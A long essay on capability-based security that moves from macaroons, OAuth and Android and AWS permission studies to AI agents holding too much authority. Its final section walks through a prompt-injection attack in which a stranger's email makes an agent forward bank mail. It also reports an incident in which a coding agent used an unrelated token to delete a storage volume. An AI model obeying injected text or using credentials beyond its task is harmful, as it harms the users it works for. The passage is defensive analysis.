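Leaks are a much greater danger. Browsers keep addresses in their history, and proxy servers and operating systems may record them too. In a reply, Meijer (2014) quoted Noah Mendelsohn's comments on a draft of Tennison's advice. Mendelsohn accepted that the risk was sometimes reasonable, but thought it a mistake to encourage such addresses because the web "is not in general designed to preserve such URL secrecy". A site can put the secret after a "#", a part of the address that browsers do not send to servers, and have a script on the page send it separately. This keeps the secret out of some logs, but not out of the browser's history or the email that contained the link.

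### Macaroons

An unguessable address gives the same access to everyone who has it. Suppose Alice keeps files with a storage service and wants a printing service to read a few of them. She could ask the storage service for an address that only allows reading those files, or run a program that forwards only requests to read them. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that its holder can restrict without doing either.

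A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called *caveats*, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short value. Nobody can calculate the value without the key, and the value does not reveal the key. The service starts with a secret root key, and each signature then becomes the key for the next one:

```
sig0 = HMAC(root key, identifier)
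sig1 = HMAC(sig0, restriction 1)
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, restriction 2)
```

The macaroon includes only the last signature. At 14:00, Alice could give the printing service access to one folder for ten minutes as follows:

1. The storage service has already given Alice a macaroon with the identifier `a81`, no restrictions, and sig0. It permits access to all her files.
2. Alice's software adds the restriction `folder = /reports` and calculates sig1 = HMAC(sig0, `folder = /reports`).
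3. It adds `time < 14:10` and calculates sig2 = HMAC(sig1, `time < 14:10`).
4. It sends the printing service the identifier, both restrictions and sig2, but not sig0 or sig1.
5. At 14:04 the printing service asks for `/reports/june.pdf` and includes the macaroon.
6. The storage service uses the identifier to find the root key, recalculates all three signatures, and confirms that the last one matches. It then checks the folder and the time, and sends the file.

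The storage service would refuse the same request at 14:11, or a request for a file in `/letters`. The printing service cannot remove the time limit because it would need sig1, which it cannot work out from sig2. It can add a restriction, such as `operation = read`, by using sig2 as the next key. Adding `time < 15:00` would not extend the time limit, because every restriction in the list must hold.

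Alice did all this without contacting the storage service, but she could use only restrictions that the storage service knows how to check. A forwarder can apply any rule its programmer can write. *Third-party caveats* reduce this disadvantage by letting another service do the checking. For example, Alice can require the user of a macaroon to be logged in as "bob" at a separate login service:

1. Alice's software makes a new key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the macaroon. The login service can read one copy, which comes with the condition "user is bob". The storage service can read the other.
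2. Bob's software sends the first copy to the login service, which checks that Bob is logged in. It returns a second macaroon, whose chain of signatures starts from the new key and which may be valid for only a minute.
3. Bob's software ties the second macaroon to the first and sends both to the storage service. Without this tie, a fake storage service could reuse Bob's proof elsewhere.
4. The storage service decrypts its own copy of the key and checks both chains.

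The storage service does not need any arrangement with the login service, and the exchange does not tell it that the user is Bob.

The main drawback of macaroons is that only the issuing service can check them, because checking requires the root key, and anyone with that key can also make a macaroon without restrictions. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledged that macaroons had no real advantage over systems like SPKI except efficiency and ease of adoption. Those advantages matter, since they also found that cloud services had made little use of certificate systems. In a talk on using macaroons, Madden (2024) gave the lack of a standard as a reason against them and called the library that serves as an unofficial standard quirky and not widely liked.

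### Live references

Two programs that keep a connection open can refer to objects by number, much as a process uses handles. The language E did this with a protocol called CapTP. Several later projects built their own versions, including Cap'n Proto, the blockchain company Agoric, and Goblins, a programming environment from the Spritely Institute. These versions cannot communicate with one another.

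Cloudflare's *Cap'n Web* (2025) describes a recent protocol of this family for JavaScript programs. Each side of a connection keeps a table of the objects it has made available to the other. At first a server's table usually has one entry, number 0, for its public functions. A client could then find out the name on its account like this:

1. The client asks the server to call `authenticate` on object 0, and includes its API key, a secret string that identifies the account.
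2. The server checks the key, creates a session object for that account, and enters it in the table as number 1.
3. The client asks the server to call `whoami` on object 1.
4. The server finds object 1 in this connection's table, calls the function, and returns the name.

The numbers go up in order, so the client can predict that the session object will be number 1 and send both requests at once. This is called *promise pipelining*, and it lets the client make the next call without waiting for an answer to cross the network.

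A client can send any number, but it can reach only objects in the table for its own connection. The same number on another connection refers to something else or to nothing. The connection therefore provides some of the protection that a kernel would. However, Cap'n Web does not check argument types at runtime, so the server has to handle a hostile client that sends, say, a list where the server expects a name.

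Cloudflare's Workers platform uses live references inside its own network. A program on Workers receives a *binding*, an object through which it can use a database or another service. Cloudflare keeps the database's secret key, so the program cannot accidentally print it in a log. Programmers can wrap a binding to narrow the access it gives. In an example from Cloudflare's *Bindings*, a wrapper around a shared store adds a customer's prefix to every storage key, so each customer's program can reach only that customer's data.

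Bindings also prevent a common form of confused deputy attack. Suppose a website lets users supply the address of a profile picture, which its server then fetches. An attacker submits the address of an internal login service that outsiders cannot reach, and the server saves that service's status page as the attacker's picture. If the server can reach the login service only through a binding, no address will reach it, so the attack fails. Cloudflare noted an exception for Workers programs that run in front of a customer's existing web server, since they could still reach that server by address.

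Live references are harder to pass to a third computer. If Bob has a reference to an object on Carol's server, he cannot give Ted the reference's number, because it works only on Bob's connection. Under Cap'n Web, Bob has to forward Ted's messages, which takes longer and stops working if Bob disconnects. OCapN, a project to unify the descendants of CapTP, instead uses a *handoff*, in which Bob signs a statement that Ted can exchange for his own reference to the object. Only Ted can redeem the statement, even if someone else intercepts it (kumavis, 2025, *Comparing OCapN and CapnWeb*).

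Live references also end with the connection. To reconnect, OCapN programs can use a *sturdyref*, an unguessable address that contains a machine's location and a long random number. The Spritely Institute's manual shows one with a 32-byte secret. Cap'n Web has no lasting references, so its clients present an API key again. Both methods depend on a secret, but the client sends it once per connection instead of with every request.

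Tallon's *Introducing OCapN, interoperable capabilities over the network* reports that the project has three draft specifications and a set of tests, which two versions of Goblins and an independent Haskell version have passed. But in June 2026 OCapN still described itself as "pre-specification". Nagra (2025) started a mailing-list thread, *capnweb*, in which Kenton Varda, the creator of Cap'n Proto and Cap'n Web, explained why he had not used OCapN. He needed to match the existing behaviour of Workers and keep the code small for browsers. He also had doubts about how OCapN detects that a remote object is no longer in use, and had not realized that working versions existed.

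### OAuth tokens and their scopes

Far more web services use OAuth, a standard that lets users give one service access to their account at another without sharing a password. Suppose Alice wants a document converter to use her online files. She logs in to the file service and approves the converter's access, and an authorization server issues the converter an *access token*. The converter sends this token with each request to the file service. The token usually has a *scope*, which lists the kinds of access it permits, such as reading files.

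An access token has some of the properties of a capability. The converter chooses which token to send, so its authority over Alice's files is not ambient. An ordinary token is also a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who has it. But the converter usually names the file separately, so the name does not carry the right to use the file.

A broadly scoped token can make the service that holds it a confused deputy. Suppose a PDF converter holds a token for all of Alice's files, and a colleague can edit one shared report. The colleague inserts an image into the report, using the address of a private salary chart, then requests a PDF. The converter uses Alice's token to fetch the chart and sends the colleague a PDF that includes it. A token for the report alone would not have let the converter fetch the chart.

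A token that does not name a particular server creates another risk, because a hostile server that receives it can use it at other servers. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving each token the minimum access and limiting it to one server, or a small set if that is not feasible. It also recommends limiting the token to particular resources and actions there. The server must then check these limits on every request. But *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) says that limiting tokens to particular servers had proved "prohibitively cumbersome" for many deployments.

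The converter also cannot weaken an ordinary OAuth token before passing it to a helper, so it has to ask the authorization server for another one. Madden's talk described how to avoid this by issuing OAuth tokens as macaroons. The holder can then add limits on scope, server or expiry, and the earliest expiry time applies.

### Theft, revocation and records

| Mechanism | What a thief can do with a copy | How to end access early | Who can check it |
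|---|---|---|---|
| Unguessable address | Everything the address permits | Disable the address for everyone who has it | The service |
| Macaroon | Whatever its restrictions still allow | Refuse its identifier, or stop issuing a proof it requires | A service with the root key |
| Ordinary OAuth token | Everything its scope permits | Revoke it at the authorization server | The authorization server, or any server with the right public key if the token is signed |
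| OAuth token bound to a key | Nothing without the private key | Revoke it at the authorization server | As above, with an extra check of the key |
| Live reference | Nothing outside the connection | Disable the object or close the connection | The program at the other end |

DPoP, which Fett and colleagues specified, binds an OAuth token to a key. The client creates a public and a private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. For each request, the client signs a fresh proof with the private key. The proof covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number, and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the token. The server receiving the request checks the signature and confirms that the key belongs to the token. Someone who finds the token in a log therefore cannot use it without the private key.

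This does not help if malicious code runs inside the client, because that code can use the private key too. It can even sign proofs with future times and send them to the attacker with the token, unless the server requires each proof to include a recent unpredictable value.

Binding a token to a key also makes it less useful as a capability, because the client can no longer give a helper the token alone. As a compromise, Alice can leave her own macaroon unbound and add a restriction to the printing service's copy that ties it to that service's key. She could then email the copy, and nobody else who read the message could use it. Anyone who stole Alice's own copy could still use it, though.

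Quick revocation conflicts with offline checking. If a signed token contains its own permissions and expiry time, a server can check it without contacting the issuer. But if the issuer cancels the token, the server will keep accepting it until it expires or the server gets an updated list of cancelled tokens. Birgisson and colleagues therefore saw an advantage in macaroons taking so little computation to make that each could last only seconds, though clients must then keep contacting whoever issues new ones.

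These mechanisms also leave different records. If Alice sends ten people the same unguessable address, the service's log shows that someone used it, but not which of them. A separate address for each person would show whose copy was used. Cloudflare runs the platform at both ends, so it can log every call to a database and list which programs have a binding to it. Like an access control list, that list shows only which programs have permission to use the database.

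## Why capabilities keep returning and seldom become the default

Cloudflare's bindings are a recent version of an idea from 1966, and many other versions came in between. Yet in *Capabilities in production systems*, a mailing-list discussion among capability designers, Karp (2025) expected that many readers had heard someone say, "If capabilities are so great, why is nobody using them."

### Why the idea returns

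Access control lists usually name user accounts, which works well enough for protecting people who share a computer from one another. The lists do not help when one user runs code from several parties that do not trust each other. Engineers tend to return to capabilities when such code has to share a machine, a web page or a process.

Many of the later cases fit this pattern. Caja and Hardened JavaScript were for pages and programs that mix code from several sources, and WASI is mainly for running one company's code inside another's software. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides on the principles of 1975, gives an early example of the problem. Browser plug-ins ran unprotected in the browser's memory, and a bug in the popular Shockwave plug-in let hostile websites read a user's email. Capsicum fits with a small change, since a user may trust whoever wrote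 `tcpdump`, but a hostile packet can put the program under an attacker's control.

The older machines fit this explanation less well. Plessey wanted to contain faulty processors, Hydra's designers wanted users to write their own file systems, and IBM was selling a database computer. Levy wrote in *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* that interest in capabilities came from object-based programming, and that capabilities would succeed or fail with it. He also suspected that most designers had left out revocation because they were not very worried about security. Object-oriented programming succeeded on ordinary processors, but capability hardware nearly disappeared. Once programmers could have objects without special hardware, protection was the main reason left to build capability systems.

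Distrust of programs creates a need to divide authority more finely than by person, and capabilities are one of several ways to do that. Java's designers used the Security Manager instead. Android runs programs from a huge number of unknown developers, and its designers gave each app its own Unix user account and a list of permissions.

People also arrived at the idea independently less often than the number of returns suggests. According to the lecture slides, ideas known in 1975 keep getting independently "re-discovered", but capabilities often passed directly from one project to the next. WASI, for instance, descends from Capsicum through CloudABI, and Duffy recalls that Midori drew on KeyKOS and EROS and had some of their original designers on its team.

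### Speed

Slowness is the best-known explanation for the weak adoption of capabilities. Hydra's protected calls were slow, and Colwell measured the Intel 432 and attributed part of its slowness to its object design. Levy blamed many of the early problems on quirks of individual designs or on hardware poorly suited to the task.

Later systems support Levy's view. KeyKOS passed messages quickly, EROS performed comparably to Linux on small tests, and Capsicum did not measurably slow `tcpdump`. None of them became the default either, so slowness cannot explain much after the 1980s. Slow checks were also one reason few people used Java's Security Manager, so the problem is not unique to capabilities.

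Levy described another problem that faster processors do not remove. On most of the machines in the survey, an object had no owner, only a changing set of holders, so it was hard to know when to delete it. The system could count the capabilities for each object, but the counts for two abandoned objects that referred to each other would never reach zero, so it had to search for everything that users could still reach while programs went on copying capabilities. This mattered most for systems that kept capabilities on disk. A Unix file descriptor disappears when the process exits, and languages such as Java and JavaScript already search for unreachable objects for other reasons.

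### The cost of changing existing programs

A program written for Unix or Windows expects to open files by name. KeyKOS needed a version of Unix running on top of it to run such programs, EROS could not offer the standard calls without changing them, and CloudABI left many of them out. Capsicum was meant to avoid this problem, but the FreeBSD Foundation found that efforts to convert programs to use it had declined because most existing programs were not designed for a sandbox.

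Even a company that controls its platform may hesitate to impose a change. Until late 2015, Android users had to accept all of an app's permissions when they downloaded it. Android 6.0 let apps request permissions one at a time while running, and users could refuse some and still keep the app. Mayya and Viswanathan (2019), in *Delaying Informed Consent*, explain that Apple and Microsoft had forced all apps to follow comparable changes at once. Google gave developers three years because Android ran on so many kinds of hardware. During that time, apps built with the older tools kept the old rules, even on new phones. Removing the right to open files by name would be a much larger change.

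One way to avoid rewriting old programs is to run a whole copy of Linux inside one seL4 compartment, as the device that switched between two networks did. The programs then run unchanged, but they have as much authority over each other's files as before.

Designers have also passed over capabilities on new platforms, where compatibility with old software cannot be the reason. Android had no existing apps when Google designed it, but its designers still chose permission lists.

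### Misunderstandings in the research literature

Researchers often taught that capabilities were equivalent to access lists, or that they could not support revocation or confinement. Miller and colleagues attributed these beliefs to different interpretations of the term "capability".

The word "capability" also became less useful. In Karp's discussion, Jonathan Shapiro recalled that some of the people who named POSIX capabilities knew the older meaning but thought the new use was acceptable because "nobody uses the term capability in that other way anymore." Miller said he had coined "object-capability" because people had used the original term so broadly.

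These misunderstandings may have discouraged research and funding, but there is little evidence that they decided whether anyone adopted a particular system. IBM and Intel built capability machines while the mistaken beliefs were common. Linux developers who discussed EROS objected to a real problem, its incompatibility with existing programs. Engineers can also use the idea without the name. Kenton Varda told the same mailing list that he seldom says "object capability" because too few people know the term. When he did use it, in announcing Cap'n Web, he immediately listed practical benefits, and readers responded well.

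### Administrators want to see who has access

Levy listed finding out who could reach an object as one of the unsolved problems of capability systems, except in the System/38, which had user profiles. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended access lists in the upper layers of a system for much the same reason.

A written list of permissions has practical advantages. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, keeps policies that list which actions a program may perform on which resources. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) explains that an AWS tool, IAM Access Analyzer, shows when someone last used each policy, so an administrator can find and remove unused ones. Nobody could do this for secret web addresses that people have emailed to each other.

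An administrator can read a policy and still learn little from it. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) studied 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs called functions on demand. In 630 of them, the policy used a wildcard to specify resources, and in 354 the wildcard covered every resource in the account. Such a policy may let a function read every stored file, including unrelated applications' data, and it does not show which file the function was supposed to read.

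Central policies can also change without their users noticing. In December 2021, AWS accidentally changed a policy to let its support service read stored files, when the service should have been able to see only information about them.

A capability system can provide a similar list if one organization creates all the connections, as with Cloudflare's bindings and Fuchsia's manifests. Wanting such a list is therefore a stronger reason to reject capabilities that people can copy anywhere than to reject these managed systems.

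### Developers gain little from asking for less

An app's developer has to do the work of removing a permission, but the user gets most of the benefit. The developer may even profit from excessive access, for example by using personal data for advertising.

Mayya and Viswanathan looked for such behaviour among the 13,599 most popular Android apps over 24 months. Apps that had asked for more permissions than they needed took longer to move to Android 6.0, and the delay was more likely if the permissions were not essential to the app. They interpreted this as a strategy for keeping access to personal data. They argued that cost was an unlikely reason, because developers of popular apps could afford the upgrade. They also ruled out the need to support users' old phones, because an upgraded app could still ask for permissions at download on those phones. The delays hurt the apps in the marketplace,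 they found.

Other evidence suggests that many developers request too many permissions by mistake, or because nobody has pointed it out. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) describes a warning that Google introduced in August 2017 in the console where developers publish Android apps. For each app, an algorithm used app descriptions and data on which apps users viewed together to find between 150 and 200 others with similar functions. If the app requested a permission that almost none of the similar apps did, its developer received a warning. Google also told the developer that unnecessary requests could make the app less visible in its store.

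Of the apps that received this warning, 59 percent removed permissions. Some would have done so anyway, since developers also remove permissions when they change a library or a feature, but Peddinti and colleagues reported that the warning significantly increased the rate. Many developers will evidently request fewer permissions if someone identifies the permission and gives them a commercial reason to remove it.

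Poor incentives don't explain excess permissions in cloud accounts either, because the developer's own organization usually owns the data and would suffer from a break-in. Yet Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that 47.7 percent of the applications they studied had more permissions than the code seemed to need.

### Knowing what a program needs

To give a program the least authority, someone has to know what it will do. The lecture slides advise working out exactly what a program requires, which they say "is not easy". One method is to start with no permissions and add one whenever something fails, but it is hard to test every feature. Another is to analyse the code. Peddinti and colleagues concluded that neither method is complete, because tests don't run all the code and analysis cannot examine code that an app downloads later.

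#### Android in 2011

*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) reported the first large measurement. Its tool, Stowaway, found the system functions an app called and worked out which permissions they required. This was difficult even for researchers, because Android's documentation gave the requirements for only 78 functions, while the paper's tests found requirements for 1,259.

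Stowaway found unneeded permissions in 323 of 900 apps, or about 36 percent. When Felt and colleagues checked 40 other apps by hand, they confirmed 39 of the tool's 42 warnings. More than half of the apps that had unneeded permissions and that the tool could analyse fully had only one such permission, which suggests that developers were confused rather than trying to collect access. Developers had copied incorrect advice from message boards, or had left in permissions they needed only for testing.

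Some developers had also misunderstood how to use a deputy. An app could take a picture with less authority by asking Android's own camera app to do it, which required no camera permission. Yet 81 percent of the apps with an unneeded camera permission contained code that did this.

Felt and colleagues noted one incentive for developers to request extra permissions from the start. Android would not update an app automatically if the new version needed more permissions, so requesting them early could avoid interrupting users later.

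#### Newer measurements

Unneeded permissions were still common among popular apps in 2026. Liao and Xing (2026), in *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, analysed 9,875 Android apps with at least 10 million downloads each and found that 19.77 percent declared permissions their code did not use. About 40 percent of these unneeded requests concerned personal data. Of the apps with unneeded permissions, 248 still requested BROADCAST_STICKY, which Android had deprecated in version 5.0.

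When Liao and Xing checked samples by hand, between 70 and 83 percent of the permission warnings were correct. If that rate holds for the whole set, the tool correctly flagged about 14 to 16 percent of the apps, and it may have missed others. The study cannot show that developers have improved since 2011, because it used different apps and a different tool. It also left out almost a third of the selected apps, mostly large ones that took too long to analyse.

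The reasons have changed little. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) notes that development tools do not make programmers remove obsolete permissions. To correct an old permission list, a developer has to investigate every entry while under pressure to release new features.

A user can also approve more than the screen shows. Android puts related permissions into groups, and once a user has approved one permission, the system may grant another in the same group without asking. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) examined 2.24 million apps with several available versions. In 17 percent, a later version gained permissions this way.

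The gap is wider in cloud applications. Yeboah-Duako and Datta compared each application's written policy with the requests in its code. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. In 88.6 percent of the applications, all functions shared one policy. One task management application had five functions that each needed one permission. Its shared policy gave each function six, so the function that only listed tasks could also delete them.

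Other applications kept permissions for features that their developers had removed or never finished. In one application, 517 of 570 grants came from a deployment service that the running program did not need. Writing a separate policy for each function helped, but these policies still usually allowed more than necessary.

To check their results, Yeboah-Duako and Datta tried running five of the applications with reduced policies. One would not start even with its original policy. Among the functions they could compare, they found one genuine failure, where their tool had overlooked a request made through another company's library. The tool may have missed similar requests in the larger set, so some of the permissions it marked as unnecessary may have been needed. The applications also came from public code, and companies may manage their live accounts more carefully.

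Access Analyzer can generate a policy from a user's recent activity, but the policy may be too strict. For example, a program that restores old records once a year would lose permission to do so if it hadn't restored any during the period the tool examined.

These studies count a permission as necessary if the program uses it at all, which is a generous standard. A messaging app that reads the whole photo library to attach one picture would meet that standard. Researchers can tell from the code that the app reads photos, but not which photo it needs at a given time, because that depends on what the user wants to send.

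#### Asking the user

Android's designers first tried to obtain that knowledge by showing users a list of permissions before installation. In 2011, Felt, Ha and colleagues tested those screens with an online survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25, reported in *Android Permissions*. In both, 17 percent of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3 percent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed, and 42 percent of laboratory participants did not know that permissions existed.

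The permission screens had some effect. One in five laboratory participants could describe a time when they had canceled an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues thought that these users might protect others by writing reviews. But users could only accept every permission or do without the app.

Requests at run time are easier to judge because they can appear when the user tries to use a feature. In the 2017 study *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, participants accepted 84 percent of requests. They refused 23 percent of microphone requests but only 10 percent of calendar requests. One of the main factors in their decisions was whether they expected the app to need the permission. They said they were comfortable with 90 percent of the permissions they had granted, so they may have agreed to the rest reluctantly.

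Users can, however, be comfortable with run-time permissions without understanding them. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* combined the settings of 4,636 Android users with interviews and surveys, and found several common misunderstandings about these permissions. Developers can also lose the benefit of asking at run time by asking too early. Liao and Xing identified 744 apps that appeared to request permissions at startup, before the user had chosen a feature.

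Some decisions make little sense to a user at any time. Midori treated even the clock as a capability, and Duffy doubted that his mother would want to decide whether a program could use it. He thought the system should grant some capabilities automatically and combine others into groups. The Midori team spent much less effort on these questions than on the system's architecture.

### The powerbox

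A user who picks a photo to send has already said which photo the app needs. A *powerbox* is a trusted chooser that treats this selection as permission. Suppose a user wants to send a picture with a messaging app that has no access to the photo library:

1. The user presses "Attach photo", and the app asks the system to open the photo picker.
2. The picker, a separate program with access to the library, shows the photos. The app cannot see them.
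3. The user selects one.
4. The picker gives the app access to that photo and no others.

The shell does something similar when a user types `cat < a > b`. The task already requires the user to name the files, so there is no separate security prompt.

CapDesk, the desktop written in E, used this method for ordinary documents. An editor started without access to the user's files and received access to a file when the user opened it. But programs had to follow CapDesk's rules, and existing Windows software did not.

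Polaris, a later project at Hewlett-Packard, applied the idea to unmodified programs on Windows XP. It ran each program in a restricted account. When the user opened a document, Polaris copied it to a place that account could reach, then copied any changes back to the original. The program still opened its copy by name, but it could open little else. Polaris showed that designers can reduce the work of changing programs by replacing the file chooser instead.

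*User-driven access control*, which Franziska Roesner and colleagues proposed in 2012, extended the method to devices such as cameras. The system supplies buttons that apps can place on their screens. If the user presses the camera button, the system gives the app access to the camera for that action. The system has to draw the button and check the press itself, or an app could disguise the button as something else.

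Powerboxes are now common, though few people call them that. When someone uploads a file to a website, the browser shows the user's files and gives the page only the selected one. Sandboxed Mac programs receive documents through a system file dialog, which Apple does call Powerbox. Recent versions of Android and iOS have photo pickers that give an app only the selected photos, so the app doesn't need permission to read the whole library.

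The method works poorly when a task gives the user no natural point at which to choose a file. A backup program must read files that the user will never select individually, and a search program must read files before the user knows which one matters. Some documents also depend on files the user hasn't selected. For example, a web page stored on disk may need the pictures in the same folder. Designers can let the user select a folder instead, but people may then choose their whole home directory to save time.

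A hostile program can also trick the user into granting access. It might ask for a tax return to "verify" an account, and the powerbox will supply whatever file the user picks. The powerbox does not control what a program does with a file after receiving it, so a program given one private photo can send it anywhere its network access allows.

A powerbox protects users only if programs have no easier way to get the same data. If an app can still request access to the whole photo library, its developer may prefer to ask for that once rather than open the picker each time.

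### Capabilities under other names

Several people in Karp's discussion rejected its premise. Varda argued that capabilities are "very common in successful systems", but that people do not always call them capabilities or use them in a pure form. His examples were Binder, which Android programs use to send messages to each other, and Mojo, which does the same for the parts of the Chrome browser. Miller added file descriptors and object references in memory-safe languages. William Leslie pointed to modern Linux graphics, where an ordinary program can prepare an image and pass a descriptor for it to the program that controls the display.

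John Kemp also counted the sharing links in Google Docs and Dropbox as capabilities. Charlie Landau objected that anyone can publish a link, which makes confinement impossible. Karp had himself used Google Docs links as an example, but said they did not properly let a holder pass on weaker access.

These examples resemble the layered design that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975. When a Unix program opens a file, the kernel checks the file's access permissions and returns a descriptor. The program then uses the descriptor to read the file, and the kernel does not check the permissions again. On most computers in use today, people manage accounts and access control lists, while programs work with something close to capabilities underneath.

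Whether this produces least privilege depends on how the layers combine. Shapiro described systems in which a program needs both a capability and the approval of another mechanism, such as an access list, so the capability adds a limit. Capsicum's capability mode works this way, since a process needs a suitable descriptor and Unix file permissions still apply. On ordinary Unix, a program can use a descriptor or open the file by name, so the descriptor adds no limit.

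Android has a similar weakness. An app can use Binder to call a system service, but the service then checks which permissions the app has. In 2011, Felt and colleagues found that these checks were not made in one central place, so protection depended on Android's programmers adding one wherever it was needed. Varda is right that the mechanism is widespread, but most of these systems also keep the ambient authority that capability designers wanted to remove.

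### How many cases each explanation fits

To rank the explanations, the table counts the systems whose records show each obstacle. A system with several obstacles is counted once for each. The table includes Java's Security Manager, Android's permissions and AWS policies because they also tried to limit what programs could do.

| Explanation | Systems it fits | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
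| Existing programs are costly to change | Nine: KeyKOS, EROS, seL4, Fuchsia, Capsicum, CloudABI, E, Joe-E, Hardened JavaScript | Polaris ran unmodified programs, and Android chose permission lists without old apps to support |
| Nobody knows exactly what a program needs | Seven: Hydra, Java's Security Manager, Capsicum, LavaMoat, WASI, Android, AWS Lambda | A powerbox can learn it from the user's choice |
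| Checks or protected calls are slow | Three: Hydra, the Intel 432, Java's Security Manager | KeyKOS, EROS and Capsicum were fast enough |
| Administrators want lists | Two: Multics, the System/38 | Cloudflare and Fuchsia can list connections too |
| Developers gain little | Two: Android, Chromium on FreeBSD | Many Android developers responded to a warning |
| Researchers misunderstood capabilities | None clearly | Companies built capability systems anyway |

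The count favours problems that engineers write down. Engineers usually report when a program was hard to convert, but a company has little reason to disclose that it wanted more data than it needed. Poor incentives may therefore matter more than their place in the table suggests.

One leading reason, the work of changing programs, helps explain why capabilities in particular did not replace access lists. The other, not knowing what a program needs, makes least privilege difficult under either system, as the permissions on Android and AWS show. A new platform can avoid the first problem. Customers of Cloudflare Workers, for example, write programs for its bindings from the start, but somebody still has to decide which bindings each program gets.

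## How AI agents come to hold too much authority

A developer who chooses bindings for a program on Workers at least knows what the program is for, but an *AI agent* may get a different job every time someone uses it. An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and gives it tools, such as ones for reading mail or running code. The user types a task, and the model writes a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

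An AI agent's model reads the user's task, the descriptions of its tools, and any mail or web pages it has fetched as one stretch of text. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone puts text into that material so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Telling the model to obey only the user does not solve the problem, because agents often need instructions from elsewhere, such as a tool's documentation. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares this reliance on outside instructions to programs that load new code as they run. A browser can restrict a script according to the site it came from, but an agent has no reliable way to tell where an instruction came from.

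### A deputy that reads mail

Suppose Alice wants a summary of recent mail about a product launch. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to find and use tools, lists mail summarizers that can also send and delete mail as a common example of excess permissions. With such an agent, an attack could go as follows:

1. Alice connects the agent to her mail account. Its access token permits reading, sending and deleting mail.
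2. Mallory, a stranger, sends Alice a message about the launch. Below a few ordinary sentences, Mallory adds an instruction to forward the latest message from Alice's bank to Mallory's address.
3. Alice asks the agent to find mail about the launch, summarize it, and save the summary in a text file.
4. The model requests a search. The program runs it with Alice's token and adds the results, including Mallory's message, to the model's input.
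5. The model treats Mallory's instruction as part of the task. It requests the bank's message, then asks to send it to Mallory.
6. The mail service checks the token, finds that it permits sending, and sends the message.

The agent is a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing file. The check at step 6 correctly allows the request, because Alice may send mail to anyone, but nothing in the request shows that the address came from Mallory. At Tymshare, the user who misdirected the compiler had also started it, whereas Mallory needs only Alice's email address to misdirect her agent.

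*Beyond OAuth* (2026) traces the problem to token scopes, which permit a whole type of operation, such as sending mail, when a task like Alice's calls for particular operations on particular things. The address in Mallory's message comes with no right to send mail there, but a token that permits sending mail lets the agent do it anyway.

If Alice's token had permitted only reading, the attack would have failed at step 6. Mallory could still have put false statements into the summary, because Alice wants the summary to depend on what people wrote to her.

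*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a reported attack of this kind on GitHub. An instruction in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The attack depended on the agent having private data, text from a stranger, and a way to send data out, all at once. A system that examines each tool call separately can miss such an attack because every call may look ordinary.

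Such attacks often work in tests. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes GrantBox, which gives agents real tools and the privileges to use them. Across 50 attempts to hijack those privileges, attacks succeeded on average 90.55 percent of the time against agents that chose each step after seeing the last result, and 79.05 percent of the time against agents that first wrote a plan. The researchers designed these attacks to be sophisticated, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents meet such attacks in ordinary use.

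### A job nobody knew in advance

Android's permission lists depend on each app doing a fixed set of things. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has only a task in ordinary language, which the user can change at any time. It has no app developer to write a permission list and no fixed program to check the list against.

The task contains some of the information that a policy needs. A user who types "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" has picked out one entry in a project's issue tracker, much as a user picks a photo in a powerbox. In GitLab, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. But a system has to work this out from a sentence instead of a click, and many requests are vaguer. Alice named only a topic, so the agent had to search her mail before anyone knew which messages mattered.

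If the user then asks for a summary of issue 745, the agent no longer needs to write comments, so its permissions should change. But the model's input may now include text by strangers, which could influence any new policy the system derives from that input. Christodorescu and colleagues note that clearing the input first is secure but makes the agent less useful, because it loses what it has already read.

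Granting an agent broad authority at the start is easier than adjusting its permissions for each task. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding agent with a common kind of GitHub token, which lets it call about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would have prevented the GitHub attack. But the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository.

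Approving each action separately is impractical because one instruction can lead to many actions. Over four weeks, the security company BeyondTrust counted about 132,000 prompts to coding agents on its customers' computers (Trent, 2026, *One Prompt, Ten Commands*). The agents responded by requesting about 1.28 million shell commands, nearly ten per prompt. The operating system treats most of these commands as the user's own actions, so it applies the user's rights to them.

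### PocketOS

An agent with too much authority can do great damage without any attacker. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which the company used for testing. It ran into a mismatch of credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume.
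2. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent a deletion request with the token to Railway, the company's cloud provider.
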